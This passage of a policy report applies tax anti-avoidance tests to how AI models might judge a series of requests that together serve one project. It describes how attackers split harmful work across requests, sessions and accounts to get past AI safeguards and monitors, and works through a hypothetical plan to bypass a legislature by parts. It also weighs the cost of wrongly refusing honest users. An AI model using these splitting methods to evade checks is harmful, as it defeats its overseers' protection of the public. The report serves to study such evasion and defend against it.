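The Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA) audited the settlement twice. TIGTA's *The Settlement Initiative for Investors in a Variety of Bond and Option* (2006) judged it successful. TIGTA's later *Despite the Success Achieved, the Son of Boss Settlement Had Little Impact* found that it had done little to improve investors' later compliance in filing returns and paying tax. That finding concerns filing and paying on time, not the use of shelters, so it does not prove that the settlement failed to deter shelter use. But it is a reason not to treat the $3.7 billion recovered as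 evidence of better behaviour.

Some taxpayers who held out kept their savings because the IRS missed its deadline, though no court had approved the scheme. In *United States v. Home Concrete & Supply* (2012), which involved a similar shelter, the Supreme Court ruled that the IRS had three years to challenge an inflated cost, not the six it had claimed. Congress extended the limit in 2015, too late for cases like this one.

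#### The KPMG agreement

On August 29, 2005, the accounting firm KPMG admitted criminal wrongdoing and agreed to pay $456 million. The IRS's *KPMG to Pay $456 Million for Criminal Violations* (2005) called it the largest criminal tax case ever filed. According to Law Journal Newsletters' *The KPMG Tax Shelter Prosecutions* (2005), the shelters KPMG sold from 1996 to 2002 generated at least $11 billion in false losses and cost the government at least $2.5 billion. Some of these shelters were versions of Son of BOSS, so these sums overlap with the ones in the settlement.

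In this report's terms, the case had moved from avoidance to evasion, since the Justice Department accused individuals of preparing false returns and hiding their actions from the IRS. The department put KPMG's fees at $115 million or more, so the firm paid about four times what it had earned, a far stronger deterrent than taking back the fee. Even so, a firm that cared only about money would have expected to profit from the shelters unless it saw at least a 25% chance of paying that much. The threat of a conviction, which could have destroyed the firm, probably mattered more.

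The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. drops criminal case against KPMG* reported that prosecutors dropped the charge after KPMG met their terms, while 16 former partners and two others still faced trial. A judge later dismissed the charges against 13 defendants because prosecutors had pressured KPMG to stop paying the defendants' legal fees. A jury convicted three of the others in 2008. The law firm Jenkens & Gilchrist, which had written many opinions for shelters, closed in 2007. The campaign seems to have been better at getting large professional firms to stop selling shelters than its mixed record in court suggests.

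### From derivatives to valuations

The schemes that replaced Son of BOSS depended less on clever readings of technical rules and more on an expert's estimate of a value.

An owner who permanently gives up the right to develop land can deduct the value of that right as a charitable gift, called a conservation easement. In a syndicated version, a promoter sells shares in a partnership that owns land, gets an appraisal far above what the land cost, and divides the deduction among the investors. Suppose an investor pays 100 and gets a deduction of 450. At a tax rate of 37%, the deduction saves 166.5 in tax, so the investor gains 66.5 even if the land is never worth anything.

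The IRS listed these deals as abusive in December 2016. The Tax Court set that notice aside in 2022 because the IRS had not consulted the public; the notice in *Mann Construction* had been set aside for the same reason. A formal regulation replaced the 2016 notice in 2024. A law Congress passed in December 2022 denies most such deductions if they exceed two and a half times what the investors put in. At a 37% rate, an investor who pays 100 and deducts the maximum of 250 saves 92.5 in federal tax, less than the 100 paid.

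The limit has exceptions, including one for partnerships that have held the land for at least three years, so planners willing to wait may still avoid it. But the limit removes most of the profit without requiring a court to judge anyone's purpose.

For older deals, the courts still have to value the land. In *Ranch Springs v. Commissioner* (2025), investors deducted nearly $26 million for an easement that the Tax Court valued at less than $400,000. In January 2024, a federal judge in Atlanta sentenced the promoters Jack Fisher and James Sinnott to 25 and 23 years in prison for a scheme that produced more than $1.3 billion in false deductions.

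Small captive insurers like Dr. Patel's depend on the price of insurance in much the same way. The Tax Court first ruled against one in *Avrahami v. Commissioner* in 2017 and has rejected many since. In January 2020 the IRS said that nearly 80% of the taxpayers it had offered a settlement had accepted. Nelson Mullins' *Economic substance has drawn renewed IRS attention* reports that the agency used the codified doctrine sparingly for years, then began raising it and its penalties aggressively in 2022.

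The legal principle was never in much doubt in either kind of scheme. A donor can deduct only what a gift is worth, and a business can deduct premiums only for real insurance. The authorities mainly had to establish the facts one appraisal or policy at a time, which is slow even when they nearly always win.

### Did standards make the difference?

The American law professor David Weisbach made one of the best-known cases for standards in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999). He argued that a rule written for ordinary transactions will tax unusual ones too lightly, which hardly matters until planners start copying the unusual ones. Lawmakers can add another rule for every gap, which makes the law longer and creates new gaps, or they can adopt a standard that lets courts deny the benefit to anyone who exploits a gap. If courts do that reliably, planners have no reason to look for gaps, and the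 original rule can stay simple.

ACM closely fits Weisbach's account of the problem. Spreading the cost over several years makes sense for someone who sells a business for a share of its future profits. The practice became a shelter only when a bank designed a sale to fit the regulation.

The dates fit Weisbach's solution less well. *Gregory* already supplied a standard, and KPMG kept selling shelters for years after the Third Circuit ruled in *ACM*. Its clients could reasonably expect that nobody would examine their returns closely enough to apply that standard. Shelter use declined after the IRS had obtained client lists and prosecutors had threatened the advisers. His argument therefore explains why a standard is useful once an authority has found a scheme, but planners have little reason to stop if they do not expect the standard to be applied to them.

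In *Making Tax Law More Certain* (2003), the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite argued that principles give more certainty than precise rules when the subject is complex, changes fast and involves a lot of money, because people keep redesigning their deals around the rules. He accepted that precise rules give more certainty about simple, stable matters. He wanted binding principles that would override the specific rules when the two conflicted, with the rules serving as illustrations.

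The shift from the BOSS tax shelter to its successor, Son of BOSS, supports him. The IRS described BOSS in a notice in December 1999 and had to issue another notice for Son of BOSS eight months later. An adviser who asked only whether the client had lost any money would have got the same answer for both shelters.

Braithwaite also expected regulators and advisers to develop a shared understanding of each principle. That may help explain why large British firms left the market, although HMRC's closer supervision, bad publicity and new penalties could explain it too. It does not explain the promoters who remain, who are mostly outside the professions and keep selling schemes that HMRC says do not work. The easement shelters are a harder case for his view, because Congress had to add a numerical limit even though everyone knew the principle.

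Joseph Isenbergh, another American law professor, objected to this way of thinking in *Musings on Form and Substance in Taxation* (1982). He argued that many tax concepts exist only because a statute created them, so there may be no deeper "substance" for a judge to find. A judge who looks for it anyway is choosing a new rule and presenting it as the old one. Isenbergh wanted courts to apply the statute and leave Congress to repair it.

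This explains many of the government's defeats. Canada Trustco kept its depreciation because the law based it on cost, and the Benensons kept their DISC because Congress had designed it to be empty. McKee's complaint in *ACM* is much the same as Isenbergh's. Blank and Staudt's results are a problem for the other side as well. If complexity and refund claims predict the outcome better than business purpose does, judges may be reacting to signs of abuse and using the official test to justify the result.

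But the same study weakens the related objection that nobody can predict what courts will do. Blank and Staudt found a pattern steady enough for lawyers on both sides to use, so an adviser with a complicated plan and a large refund claim could have seen the risk of losing in court.

Isenbergh's remedy also has a drawback. Congress took six years to limit syndicated easements after the IRS listed them, and the limit applied only to later gifts. If courts had no standard to fall back on, the first people to find each gap in a statute, who tend to have the best advisers, would usually keep what they had saved.

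## Applying the tests to a series of requests made to an AI

An AI that judges requests one at a time can help with every part of a project that it would refuse as a whole. It is much like an official who sees only the liquidation in the 100-unit example. In August 2026, Cisco's security research group Talos found that criminals split harmful work into requests that each look harmless, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions*. A request sequence is several requests that may together serve one project. An AI needs a way to decide when to judge the sequence instead of its parts.

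### What developers and researchers propose

The *Model Spec* (2025) is OpenAI's public statement of how it wants its models to behave. The rules below come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list two later revisions, in December 2025 and August 2026. Apart from some small edits, the changes they describe mostly concern teenagers, false premises and the limits of what models can do.

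OpenAI wants its models to set aside a user's request if it conflicts with "either the letter or the implied intent" of a higher-ranking rule. A request can therefore be refused if it complies with a rule's wording but defeats its purpose, which resembles the way British judges read tax statutes after *Ramsay*. OpenAI also tells models to lean towards treating the earlier conversation as relevant when they can't tell whether a user is following up or changing the subject. It wrote that default to resolve conflicting instructions, but the default also gives a model some reason to read requests together.

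Other rules have the opposite effect. OpenAI tells its models to refuse when a user reveals an illicit purpose, even if they would give someone else the same information. In its example, the model should refuse to help a person who is building a spherical bomb and wants the volume so they can buy enough explosives. If someone just asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre, the model should calculate it. When the purpose is unclear, the model should assume good intentions, and it must never ask about the purpose to decide whether to refuse.

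A person who keeps quiet about their purpose therefore does better than one who explains it, just as a planner who signs nothing escapes the binding commitment test. OpenAI knowingly accepts some of this risk. Its models may tell a shopkeeper which shoplifting methods to look out for, although a thief could use the answer, and the company leaves any misuse to its usage policies. That is sensible for a single question but harder to defend for a series of requests, because by the fourth or fifth, the requests themselves are evidence of what the person wants.

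OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that a model can rely only on what it observes in the current interaction. It also lists "tracking intent over time" among the skills that will matter more as AI systems become more autonomous, and says explicit rules may not fully capture these skills. An AI would need to track intent over time to recognise a project split into separate requests.

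The security company Irregular would ignore stated intent altogether. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* describes two prompts that asked for identical actions. Three leading models refused one and complied with the other, purely because of the purpose each prompt gave. Irregular proposes that cybersecurity requests should instead be rated low, moderate or high on five questions about their content:

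- How much of an attack would the answer carry out?
- How much harm could follow if the user meant to attack?
- How much expertise does the answer supply?
- How much would it help a defender?
- How often do legitimate users ask for something like it?

A developer can then turn the ratings into a policy. A very strict policy would allow only requests with low risk and at least moderate value to defenders.

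Grossberg wanted courts to ignore the intentions of related parties for a similar reason: people can disguise them too easily. But Irregular rates each prompt in isolation, and acknowledges that this may miss attackers who divide their work. Dividing the work can even lower the ratings, because the first question measures a request's share of the whole attack. Ten requests that each carry out a tenth of it might all be rated low. Irregular suggests extending the framework to sequences of prompts in future work.

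*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways of using law in the design of AI systems. One is for an AI to use methods of legal interpretation when its instructions do not clearly cover a situation. It might interpret a rule according to its purpose, apply lawyers' standard conventions for ambiguous wording, or reason from earlier decisions.

Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares AI models to judges because both must apply general language to situations nobody foresaw. He pairs Ronald Dworkin's view that judges should interpret the law in light of its underlying principles with Constitutional AI, in which developers train a model on written principles. He pairs Cass Sunstein's account of law as reasoning by analogy with training on collections of cases.

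None of these proposals uses tax doctrine as a model. Kolt and colleagues list agency, tort, property, criminal, constitutional and international law as areas of law that an AI might follow, but not tax. Applying the tax tests to requests is therefore a new argument by analogy and has to be judged on its own merits.

The case for trying it is that tax courts have spent decades on a question that comes before interpretation. A judge who knows what "reorganisation" means still has to decide whether to apply the word to one transfer or to five. Tax law also has pairs of cases, such as the two sales of restaurants to McDonald's, in which the steps were similar and the judges explained why the results differed. Such pairs would help anyone building the kind of case collection that Caputo describes.

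### Two sets of five documents

Suppose a country's legislature must approve every payment from an emergency fund. Over several weeks, an aide to the president asks an AI to draft five documents. Meanwhile, an aide at the health ministry asks for five similar documents because the ministry is merging its two regional grant offices. Assume the AI can see all five requests in each sequence.

| | President's aide | Ministry's aide |
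|---|---|---|
| **1. Definition** | What counts as an "urgent" payment | What counts as a "routine" grant |
| **2. Terms of reference** | A new office decides which payments are urgent | A merged office handles routine grants |
| **3. Transfer of powers** | Only the head of the new office may submit urgent payments to the legislature | The head of the merged office takes over the powers of the two regional heads |
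| **4. Time limit** | An urgent payment counts as approved if the legislature has not voted within five days | A routine grant counts as approved if the office has not replied within 30 days |
| **5. Timetable** | The office submits urgent payments on the first day of each recess | The office reviews applications every Monday |

The first set of documents lets the head of the new office call a payment urgent, hold it until the legislators go home, and spend the money five days later. The legislature formally keeps its approval power, but one office now exercises it. No single document reveals this, because governments define terms, create offices and set deadlines all the time. Legislators might even adopt the time limit if they had not seen the timetable.

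The merger also removes some votes. The legislature must approve every transfer of money between the two regional offices, about 40 a year. A single office would have no such transfers, and the ministry openly gives this as one reason for the merger. The legislature will still vote on the total grant budget each year. The cabinet has ordered the ministry to finish all five documents by June.

An AI would probably refuse the first project if the aide described it openly. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a California Law Review article, quotes Anthropic's instruction that its model Claude refuse to "help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic itself asks. OpenAI has promised not to let people use its models for "eroding participation in civic processes". Both are standards, so the AI has to judge what is legitimate, and a plan that works only while the legislators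 are away clearly isn't.

### Which tests separate the two sequences

The table restates each test as a question about the requests. The first three tests determine only whether to judge the requests together, while the other two also help determine whether to object.

| | President's aide | Ministry's aide | Does it separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Binding commitment:** did anything oblige the aide to ask for the later documents? | No, so the requests stay separate | Yes, the cabinet's order, so they are one project | Yes, but the wrong way round |
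| **Interdependence:** would the documents be of use without one another? | Mostly not, so they are one project | Mostly not, so they are one project | No |
| **End result:** did the aide intend the final result from the outset? | One project, if the documents prove the plan | One project, because the aide announced it | No |
| **Substantial other purpose:** is there a substantial reason besides avoiding the vote? | Yes for the whole sequence, no for the timetable | Yes | Only if the AI examines the timetable separately |
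| **PPT without its exception:** was avoiding a vote one of the principal purposes? | Yes | Yes | No, it flags both |
| **PPT with its exception:** does the result still fit the reason for the vote? | No | Probably | Yes, if the AI knows that reason |

#### Joining the requests

The binding commitment test picks out the wrong aide, because the ministry's aide is carrying out a formal decision while the president's aide is free to stop after any document. An AI that used this test would look at the whole project only when somebody had openly committed to one. Commitments are also easier to avoid here than in tax, since nobody needs a contract to send an AI another message.

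The interdependence test is more useful because the AI can apply it to the documents without guessing at motives. A definition of "urgent" has no effect until another document uses it. The timetable is the most revealing document because it makes sense only alongside the time limit. If silence did not count as approval, submitting urgent payments when nobody could vote would only delay them. But the ministry's documents also depend on each other, since the merged office can do nothing without the regional heads' powers. Most administrative projects have parts that need each other, so interdependence alone is no reason for suspicion.

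A careful planner could also make each document useful by itself. The aide might ask for a calendar of all the office's work, with the recess dates among dozens of others. Giving a request its own purpose in this way takes a few extra lines of text, while doing the same for a step in a tax plan can mean running a business for years.

Under the end result test, the AI would have to work out what each aide intended at the start. The ministry's aide explained the merger in the first message, but the president's aide explained nothing. For the president's aide, the AI would need what the court in *King Enterprises* called "tell-tale facts", such as a reference in the first document to an office that the aide has not yet mentioned.

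The words "from the outset" also cause a problem when a purpose forms partway through a series. The president's aide may have wanted only faster payments at first, and noticed the effect of a recess only when asking for the fifth document. A court might then keep the steps separate, as the Tax Court did for Penrod, whose plans changed after the merger. But the documents take away the legislature's vote no matter when the aide thought of it. The Canadian rule in *Copthorne* suits requests better, since it lets a later step join an earlier series if someone takes that step because of the series.

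#### Judging the whole

Once the AI has joined the requests, it can consider them as one direct request, as a court does when it recharacterises a series of steps. The president's aide is then asking for rules that let one office spend the emergency fund without a vote, and the ministry's aide is asking for help merging two grant offices. The AI would refuse the first request and help with the second. The joining tests did not correctly distinguish the two aides, but they allowed the AI to compare what each was asking for overall.

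Joining the requests can also help the person making them, just as joining the steps helped King Enterprises. As part of the merger, a rule that approves grants automatically after 30 days is an ordinary deadline for a slow office, though it might look like a way to escape scrutiny if the AI saw it alone.

The AI should also observe the limit that courts set in *Grove* and *Esmark*. It may combine the documents the aide asked for, but it should not add events that nobody has mentioned. It has no basis for assuming that the president will use the fund to pay supporters, or that a sixth request will seek an order dissolving the legislature. An AI that imagines enough extra steps could treat almost any series of requests as a forbidden project.

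#### Purpose and the choice of what to test

Half of the economic substance doctrine, the test of whether a step changes anything, does not carry over to requests made to an AI. In tax, a step that changes nothing is suspect, but the problem with the president's five documents is that they change a great deal.

The other half, which requires a substantial purpose besides the forbidden one, can be applied to requests made to an AI. The president's aide can reply that emergencies require fast payments. This is a good reason for the first four documents, and it may well be enough if the AI tests the sequence as a whole. The court in *Coltec* answered a similar argument by testing only the step that produced the tax benefit, and the AI can likewise test only the timetable. A payment that becomes urgent in March would have to wait for the next recess, so the timetable works against the aide's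 stated purpose. The ministry's weekly reviews, by contrast, do make grants faster.

A better adviser would have let the office submit payments at any time. That timetable would pass the test, but the legislature would regain its vote on any payment submitted while it was in session. So in this example the planner has to give up part of the result to satisfy the test, unless the office quietly holds payments back, which no document would show.

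#### The exception does most of the work

When the principal purpose test is applied to requests, avoiding a vote replaces the treaty benefit. Both aides' requests meet the test's low threshold, because the president's aide has no other convincing explanation for the timetable and the ministry has said it wants to get rid of 40 votes a year.

To apply the exception, the AI has to consider why the legislature votes. It votes on emergency payments so that elected members control the spending, and the new office defeats that purpose. The purpose of the votes on transfers is less clear. If the legislature introduced them only to keep two sets of accounts in order, the merger leaves nothing to check. The ministry is then like the company in the OECD's example that bought another 1% of the shares to qualify for a lower tax rate. But if the legislature wanted to stop ministers from moving money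 out of the poorer region, the merger defeats that purpose, and the ministry has a much weaker case.

This is the most useful of the five tests for the example, although the five documents do not contain the answer. The AI might find it in the law that introduced the votes or in the debates on that law. But even judges who have heard full argument can disagree about what a provision is for, as they did in *Alta Energy* and *Deans Knight*.

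The burden of proof matters more when the threshold is low. An AI that put the burden on the user, as the PPT in practice puts it on the taxpayer, would make the ministry's aide justify an ordinary merger. Under the Canadian GAAR, the taxpayer gets the benefit of the doubt, which is closer to OpenAI's instruction to assume good intentions. An AI could combine the two by using the PPT's low threshold to decide when to look more closely, and refusing only if the result clearly defeats the purpose of the vote.

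### What the AI could do short of refusing

Refusing every sequence that a test flags would mostly harm honest users. Suppose one in 10,000 sequences like these is an attempt to get around a legislature, and a test catches every such attempt but wrongly flags 5% of the other sequences. The test would then flag about 500 ordinary projects for each real attempt. Refusing would leave about 500 officials without help when each could have answered a question in a few seconds.

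The obvious question is what the documents are for. OpenAI doesn't let its models ask this to decide whether to refuse. A good argument for this rule is that a dishonest user can lie. But OpenAI does allow clarifying questions that help a model do the task properly. Any competent drafter would want to know whether the five days should start only when the legislature returns from recess, so the AI could ask the president's aide.

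This question works better than one about motives because the AI writes the answer into the document. If the aide says yes, the AI adds a rule that makes payments wait for a vote, and the plan no longer works. An aide who says yes dishonestly gets the same harmless draft, at least until somebody edits it. If the aide says no, the aide has now asked for the result that the five documents left unstated, and the AI has much better grounds to refuse.

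The AI should not ask too many such questions. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) warns Claude against checking in more than necessary on simple tasks, needlessly assuming bad intent, and refusing outright without considering alternatives.

The AI could instead tell the aide in a sentence what the documents would do together. An aide who had not noticed the effect can correct it, and a colleague who later reads the conversation will see the warning. This is a little like the duty to report a tax scheme, except that the AI makes the disclosure.

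The AI could also offer a different way to reach the legitimate goal. In OpenAI's example, a user wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. The model should decline to help with the signature but offer to help with an appeal. The president's aide says emergencies need fast payments, so the AI could propose a small committee of legislators that can vote during a recess. An aide who only wants speed should welcome this proposal.

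Finally, the AI could write four documents and decline the timetable, much as the EU's anti-avoidance rule lets a tax authority ignore one artificial part of an arrangement and respect the rest. It should decline openly. Anthropic wants Claude to act as a "transparent conscientious objector", so it may keep its reasons to itself but must not pass off deliberately poor work as its best. It should also tell the aide if it adds a safeguard to the timetable that the aide did not ask for. Declining the timetable helps less if the other four documents are already finished, because the aide could write a one-line timetable alone. The AI would do better to raise the question about recesses when it drafts the time limit.

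The AI should only need to ask the ministry's aide why the legislature votes on transfers between the regions. If the votes exist to keep the accounts in order, the AI can write all five documents.

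## Where an AI's position differs from a tax court's

A tax court judges a series of steps after they have been taken, with documents and sworn testimony from both sides, and it can make the loser pay. An AI asked to draft the president's five documents would have to apply the same tests to an unfinished series, relying on the aide's own account. The tests are less reliable under those conditions, though the AI also has some advantages over a tax authority.

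### What a court can see

The judge in *Penrod* learned when Jack Penrod had ordered a trademark search, what his representative had told a bank, and when the family sold its shares. People had created most of this evidence for other purposes, before any dispute, so it was a good check on what they later said in court. A court can also compel people to hand over documents, and witnesses who lie under oath risk prosecution.

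An AI usually has to judge a plan from what the person behind it writes in one conversation. If the president's aide says the legislature's leaders have approved the timetable, the AI can't call them to check. An AI agent with access to an office's email and files can check more, but the office decides which files it may open.

A court also knows how the series ended. When Hand ruled, he knew that Averill had lasted six days and done no business. After the aide's third request, the AI doesn't know whether there will be a fourth, and by the time it has enough evidence to judge the series, it may have finished most of the work. The interdependence test is especially hard to apply this early, because a document that looks useless alone may be the first part of an ordinary project.

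One benefit of judging early is that the AI can withhold a step that a court could only disregard later. The AI is in a similar position to the accountant who winds up the new company in the 100-unit example. The accountant can refuse the work but may see only one part of the plan, which is one reason legislatures require advisers who know more to report the plan.

### Linking requests and the cost to privacy

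AI companies have begun to look beyond single conversations. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) acknowledges that a message can seem harmless by itself while a pattern across conversations suggests something worse. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short-lived summaries that carry signs of risk from one conversation to the next.

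Linking gets harder when the work is divided among accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that a monitor caught nearly all divided misuse when it stayed in one place, but only about 20% when attackers spread it across accounts. It also reports that linking accounts led to earlier detection with little delay for most traffic.

A company may not know that two accounts belong to one person. In June 2025 OpenAI banned an account for violating its policies, and in February 2026 the account's owner carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's vice president of global policy told the Canadian government in a letter that the perpetrator had also used a second account (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI's system for spotting banned users who return had missed it, and the company found it only after the perpetrator's name became public.

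AI companies see even less when a user splits requests between them. A user can ask one company's model for the definition of an "urgent" payment and another's for the timetable, or run an open-weight model that no company monitors. Under the European disclosure rules, national tax authorities share the reports they receive. AI companies could share suspicious requests in a similar way, but they would have to match users' identities across services, which would be much more intrusive than linking conversations within one service.

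Even within one company, linking requests means keeping honest people's data. If one sequence in 10,000 is abusive, the company has to store the other 9,999 to find it. In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping usage data from its most capable models for 30 days because some misuse is detectable only "across many requests". It did this even for organisations that had arranged for it to retain nothing.

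Customers objected to the data retention requirement. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that businesses found it difficult to use the models with sensitive information, and that Anthropic dropped the requirement in September. The replacement combines automated monitoring with the option to keep the data in cloud storage that the customer controls, and Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases from the autumn. In August, OpenAI had announced a system that monitors for misuse without retaining prompts or answers.

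These designs protect privacy better, but they may make it harder to connect requests from different customers. A tax authority also collects a great deal of private information, but a legislature decides how much it may demand, and taxpayers can challenge a demand in court.

### Refusal is a weak sanction

If an AI declines a request, the person loses only the AI's help and can try again immediately, whereas a tax planner who loses in court gives back the tax saving and may also pay a penalty.

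Suppose an AI refuses an abusive sequence 90% of the time, and each attempt is independent. Someone who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, and after 22 tries the chance is 90%. Real attempts are not independent. An AI that recognises a project once will probably recognise a reworded version, but the person can also learn from a refusal what to leave out.

Companies can also penalize a user by closing the account. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. The totals cover every kind of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic does not offer its services, so we can learn little from them about people who split forbidden projects into smaller requests. A ban deters only people who would find it hard to open another account. OpenAI tells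 the police about imminent and credible threats to others, but a plan to get around a legislature may not break any criminal law.

The closest equivalent to cancelling a tax benefit would be to cancel what the AI helped to create. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) discusses a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues for AI agents that obey the law. The proposal includes rules that would void some AI-induced contracts and administrative acts. Under such a rule, a court could treat the president's new office as if nobody had created it. But O'Keefe and colleagues expect remedies after the event to fall short where violations are hard to detect or legal immunity protects those responsible. Both problems are likely when the planner is a government.

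### When a mistake cannot be undone

If a court wrongly allows a tax saving, the treasury loses money, and the legislature can change the law for later cases. If the tax authority finds a scheme late, it can often still collect the tax with interest, as long as it meets its deadlines.

Lost control over an institution may be harder to recover. The legislature could repeal the rules on urgent payments when it returned from recess, but it could not easily get back money the office had already spent. If the office had used that money to weaken the legislature, there might no longer be enough votes for a repeal. An AI should not assume that the aide plans this, but it can consider the possible damage when deciding how much suspicion is enough to stop.

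Wrongly refusing an honest user usually does less harm. The ministry's aide could write the documents without help, or explain the merger and ask again. So an AI has a reason to be more cautious about some requests than a court would be about a tax plan. How much more depends on how many honest people it would turn away.

### The base rate

Suppose again that one request sequence in 10,000 is abusive, but the test now catches 90% of the abusive sequences and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million sequences, 100 are abusive, and the test catches 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 that are not abusive. Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged sequences are abusive, or about one in 112.

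The same test would look excellent in court. Most ordinary tax returns never lead to a dispute, so a large share of the cases that reach a judge involve abuse. If half of those cases were abusive, about 99 of every 100 that the test flagged would be abusive. A test with a good record in tax cases could therefore perform badly when an AI applies it to everyone.

If the AI refused every flagged sequence, it would turn away 111 honest users for each abusive one. That makes sense only if stopping one abusive project matters more than avoiding 111 wrongful refusals. Stopping a plan to take over a legislature's powers might matter that much, but few projects are that dangerous.

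Asking the user a question first raises the odds that a sequence sent for review is abusive. Suppose the answer clears 95% of honest users and 20% of abusive ones, since some people lie well. A human reviewer then examines the remaining sequences, correctly identifies 90% of the abusive ones, and mistakes 5% of the honest ones for abuse.

| | Abusive | Honest | Share that is abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
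| **All sequences** | 100 | 999,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| **Flagged by the test** | 90 | 9,999 | 1 in 112 |
| **Still suspicious after a question** | 72 | 500 | 1 in 8 |
| **Condemned by the reviewer** | 65 | 25 | 7 in 10 |

The question also makes human review more practical. At ten minutes each, reviewing all 10,089 flagged sequences would take about 1,680 hours, but reviewing the 572 that remain after the question takes about 95. However, 18 abusive users get past the AI with their answers. Where the damage could be permanent, it may be better to send every flagged sequence to a reviewer and withhold the decisive document until the review is done.

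An AI can also apply the test only to kinds of requests where abuse is more common. If one in 100 requests to change a legislature's voting procedures were abusive, almost half of the requests the test flagged would be abusive.

Human reviewers have trouble with these decisions too. According to The Decoder, about a dozen OpenAI employees discussed the Tumbler Ridge perpetrator's messages in 2025, and some urged managers to contact the police. The company decided the messages did not show a credible and imminent risk. It has since loosened its criteria, and O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the same account today. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports allegations that the company's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, which OpenAI denies. British Columbia has also sued (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British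 Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

The case is a serious warning about relying on review, but it is a poor basis for setting a threshold. The public learned of this account because of what its owner later did, and does not know how many similar accounts OpenAI reviewed whose owners never hurt anyone.

### How consistent are model judgments?

The calculation assumes that the test gives the same result each time. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) checked how far model judgments vary. Five open models read real chatbot conversations and judged whether the chatbot's replies complied with each of 56 rules adapted from an early Anthropic constitution. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, including one that tells an AI to "indicate a desire solely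 for humanity's benefit", this happened in over 85% of conversations.

They then took the five most disputed rules and 5,000 conversations, and told the models to use one of 12 methods of interpretation borrowed from law, including a narrow reading like a textualist's and a broad reading based on purpose. Without instructions, the models usually leaned towards the broad reading, which puts them closer to *Ramsay* than to the judges who found for the Duke of Westminster. Giving all five models the same method generally reduced disagreement, but no method worked best for every rule. For the rule about humanity's benefit, only one of the 12 did more good than harm.

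Rewriting a rule could also help. One rule required an AI to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. Changing those words to "not promote or condone" removed about 90% of the measured disagreement between methods. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning. But a reply that doesn't mention torture clearly satisfies the new wording and arguably fails the old one, so some of the agreement may have increased because the new rule requires less.

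Those models are now old, but newer ones have similar problems. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on 500 conversations and 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's Model Spec. Each model judged the conversations against each rule separately, then against all 57 together. Judgments changed significantly for 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the model, and almost always became more lenient with the full set. In one conversation, a chatbot told a parent to try melatonin for a ten-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke the rule on regulated advice when it saw only that rule, but not when it saw all 57.

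The rule about respecting the letter and spirit of instructions, which is the one most like a test for tax avoidance, was among those judged more leniently as part of the full set than alone. A developer who tested it by itself could therefore overestimate how strictly a model would apply it in practice. Some leniency may be correct, since lawyers also read provisions in light of one another, but a judge is expected to explain why one provision limits another.

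A single model can make different choices when it applies the same principle to the same answers twice. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) found that when two models used the same principle to choose between two answers, they picked the same one 72% of the time. When one model repeated the task, it matched its earlier choice only 80.5% of the time. So most of the disagreement between models could come from each model's own inconsistency, and the rest from different readings of the principle.

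Results also depend on the task. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), the judges' agreement about safety was close to zero after allowing for chance. But in *Magis-Bench* (2026), four models ranked other models on legal tasks in almost exactly the same order. Rankings average out many individual mistakes, which can't happen when a user asks for help and gets one decision.

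Agreement does not prove accuracy, though. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared three human examiners with 26 models on Thai bar exam essays. Where the marking rules did not address a point, one examiner interpreted them differently from the other two, and none of the models reproduced that examiner's interpretation. Asking several models for a second opinion will not reveal something they all miss.

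### Reasons, precedent and appeal

Courts are inconsistent too. The Tax Court and the Seventh Circuit ruled opposite ways on the same McDonald's merger. But the Tax Court published its reasons, so the Seventh Circuit could identify what it thought was wrong, and later taxpayers could read both opinions. Courts are also bound by precedent and subject to appeal, and as He and colleagues point out, the process of training AI on written principles has no comparable protections.

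They add that legislatures leave records of what a law was for, while the people who write AI principles often do not. Hand had committee reports to consult in *Gregory*. This criticism fits the short principles in their study better than the Model Spec, which explains many of its rules and gives examples. Kolt and colleagues stress that legal rules ideally come from public and accountable institutions, whereas private companies write most of the rules for AI.

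An AI can give reasons for a refusal, but the next user may never see them. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) warns that a model's single answer to a disputed legal question can hide the alternatives. Judge Eid's dissent in *Liberty Global* lets readers see the argument that the majority rejected. An AI could similarly name the rule it applied and give the best case for reading it differently. Its developer could also publish difficult examples for later models to follow.

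Anthropic and OpenAI both let users appeal bans. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans, just over one for every ten appeals. OpenAI says only that it "may" give reasons and may reassess a decision. These appeals go back to the company that made the decision, whereas HMRC normally has to consult an advisory panel before it uses Britain's GAAR. A user whose single request is declined can usually reword it and try again, but a dishonest user would do the same.

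### What an AI can do that a tax authority cannot

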